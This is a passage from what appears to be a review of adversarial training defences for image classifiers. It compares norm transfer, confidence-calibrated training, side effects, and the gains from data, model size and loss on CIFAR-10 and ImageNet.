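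Training on all three norms should in theory fix this, but the network trained that way scores lower than the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 in all three accuracy columns. RobustBench lists that ResNet-18 as trained with generated images, which may explain its lead. If so, more data can improve robustness more than training on the attacker's norm does, though a fair test would train both networks on the same images. Each column also covers only one norm, and an attacker who could choose the norm for each image would push accuracy below the lowest of the three figures.

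On ImageNet, the architecture seems to affect how well robustness carries over from one attack norm to another. A Wide ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained against ℓ∞ attacks, keep 45.2% and 46.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 3, the Wide ResNet keeps 6.5% and the transformer 27.5%, a gap that a leaderboard using only ℓ∞ would miss. Three networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) have the three highest index values under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and rank in the top four under the other two norms.

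Scionis and colleagues list several limits of their study. The imaginary defence depends on which networks are in the pool, so adding a better one would lower every index value. All the attacks follow gradients, so the method isn't a fair test of defences that mask gradients. The pool is also a poor sample of the five families, because its networks come from different papers, differ in size and training data, and include no ensembles of separate networks. The study ranks finished networks well but doesn't show what made them robust.

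### Confidence-calibrated training

One network in the pool scored 0.0% under AutoAttack in all three norms that the attack covers. Stutz, Hein and Schiele built it in 2020 with confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Unlike the other methods, this trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, rather than to classify perturbed images correctly. At the edge of the perturbation budget, the network should give every class the same probability. In use, the system rejects any input for which its highest probability is below a threshold.

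If a system rejects low-confidence answers, an attacker must produce a wrong answer that is also confident. With a threshold of 50%, the system would reject an image if the attack left the network with 12% for "dog", 11% for the correct class "cat" and the rest spread over the other eight classes. Scionis and colleagues mention no rejection step and count an attack as successful whenever the top class is wrong, so the same image is a failure in their test. A network trained to give nearly equal probabilities at the edge of the perturbation budget will almost always fail such a test. AutoAttack needed about 195 queries per image to reduce its accuracy to zero, compared with more than 5,000 for the plain PGD network under ℓ∞.

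The 0.0% is correct for the classifier without its rejection rule, but it is almost no evidence of how robust the complete defence is. In a fair test, the attacker would maximise the probability of a wrong class, and an attack would count as a success only if that probability exceeded the rejection threshold. The results would also have to include how many clean images the system rejects, since a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Even then, the result would not be comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers under attack, because this defence also gets credit for giving no answer.

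### Side effects outside the threat model

Adversarial training also changes how networks handle unattacked inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet networks and compared adversarially trained ones with ordinary versions of the same architectures. Adversarial training made networks rely more on shape than on texture and helped them with other kinds of images, such as sketches. It lowered clean accuracy and made accuracy less even across classes, and there was a trend towards less reliable confidence estimates. The main study used only FGSM and PGD attacks, but a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

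They also found that ordinary training on the larger ImageNet-21k made transformers less robust to attack, even though it improved most other qualities. This result, like Carmon and colleagues' control experiment, suggests that the large gains in robustness from extra data depend on using that data in adversarial training.

Natural changes to an image can reverse the ranking. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog added, compared with 38.8% for the PGD-trained ResNet-50 and 22.0% for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. The training norm also affects accuracy on corrupted images. Of two WRN-70-16s trained with extra real images, the ℓ2-trained one averages 88.23% and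 the ℓ∞-trained one 82.82%.

### How much came from data, size and the loss

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench standings is 29.7 points above that of the original PGD-trained network. Published results allow a rough breakdown of that gain, using AutoAttack figures at 8/255:

| Step | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings for PGD training, including early stopping | 44.04% | 52.60% | 8.6 |
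| TRADES loss and weight averaging | 52.60% | 54.57% | 2.0 |
| 20 million generated images and six times as much training | 54.57% | 67.31% | 12.7 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with 50 million images | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.4 |
| WRN-70-16 to WRN-94-16, with 300 million images | 70.69% | 73.71% | 3.0 |

More data, larger models and longer training account for about 19 points, or nearly two thirds of the gain. Better settings for the original method account for most of the rest. The loss and weight averaging together account for two points, though weight averaging alone added more than that in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

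The order of the steps affects how much each family appears to contribute. The regularisation family would look better if it came first, because TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation beats PGD training by 3.6 points without extra data. But the weight perturbation adds only half a point once there are extra images. Losses and other regularisers therefore contribute between half a point and about four points, or at most an eighth of the total. Data and training time are harder to separate, because longer training helps only when there is enough data.

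The breakdown for ImageNet is cruder. A PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, and the leading Swin-L has 59.68%. A ConvNeXt-T, a newer network about the size of a ResNet-50, reaches 49.46%, and the largest version from the same paper reaches 57.70%. So 14.5 of the 24.7 points came with a newer architecture and its training recipe, and 8.2 came with size. None of these entries isolates the effect of the loss.

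### The families side by side

The table below gives the fairest evidence for each family, with gains in percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. For networks with no added components, AutoAttack is a reasonable substitute for an adaptive attack. The data-centric gain is measured against the same training program without generated images, a baseline that already used TRADES and weight averaging.

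| Family | Best evidence | Typical gain over PGD training | Under adaptive or similarly strong attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | Re-evaluations by Athalye and colleagues and by Croce and Hein | Baseline | Held up, losing about 3 points | 8 to 11 times ordinary training with 7 to 10 attack steps; the best single-step versions take about 40% of the time of PGD training |
| Regularisation-based | Six same-recipe comparisons by Gonçalves and colleagues | TRADES −1.6 to +2.7; MART +0.3 to +1.6 | TRADES held up; the released logit-pairing network failed | Close to PGD training; weight perturbation adds about 8% |
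| Ensemble | Li and colleagues' comparison of seven methods | | The diversity methods tested without adversarial training failed | With three members, about three times the computation for both training and use |
| Data-centric | Wang and colleagues' tests at a fixed training length | +9.0 with a million generated images | Held up | Generating the images; six times as much training for the best WRN-28-10 result |
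| Representation-level | 18 same-recipe comparisons of A3 by Gonçalves and colleagues | +0.9 to +4.3 for A3 | Feature scattering failed and MeanSparse lost its gain; no attack designed for A3 | For A3, under 1% more computation in use |

The gain for ensembles is blank because no study compares an ensemble of robust networks with one PGD-trained network that took the same computation.
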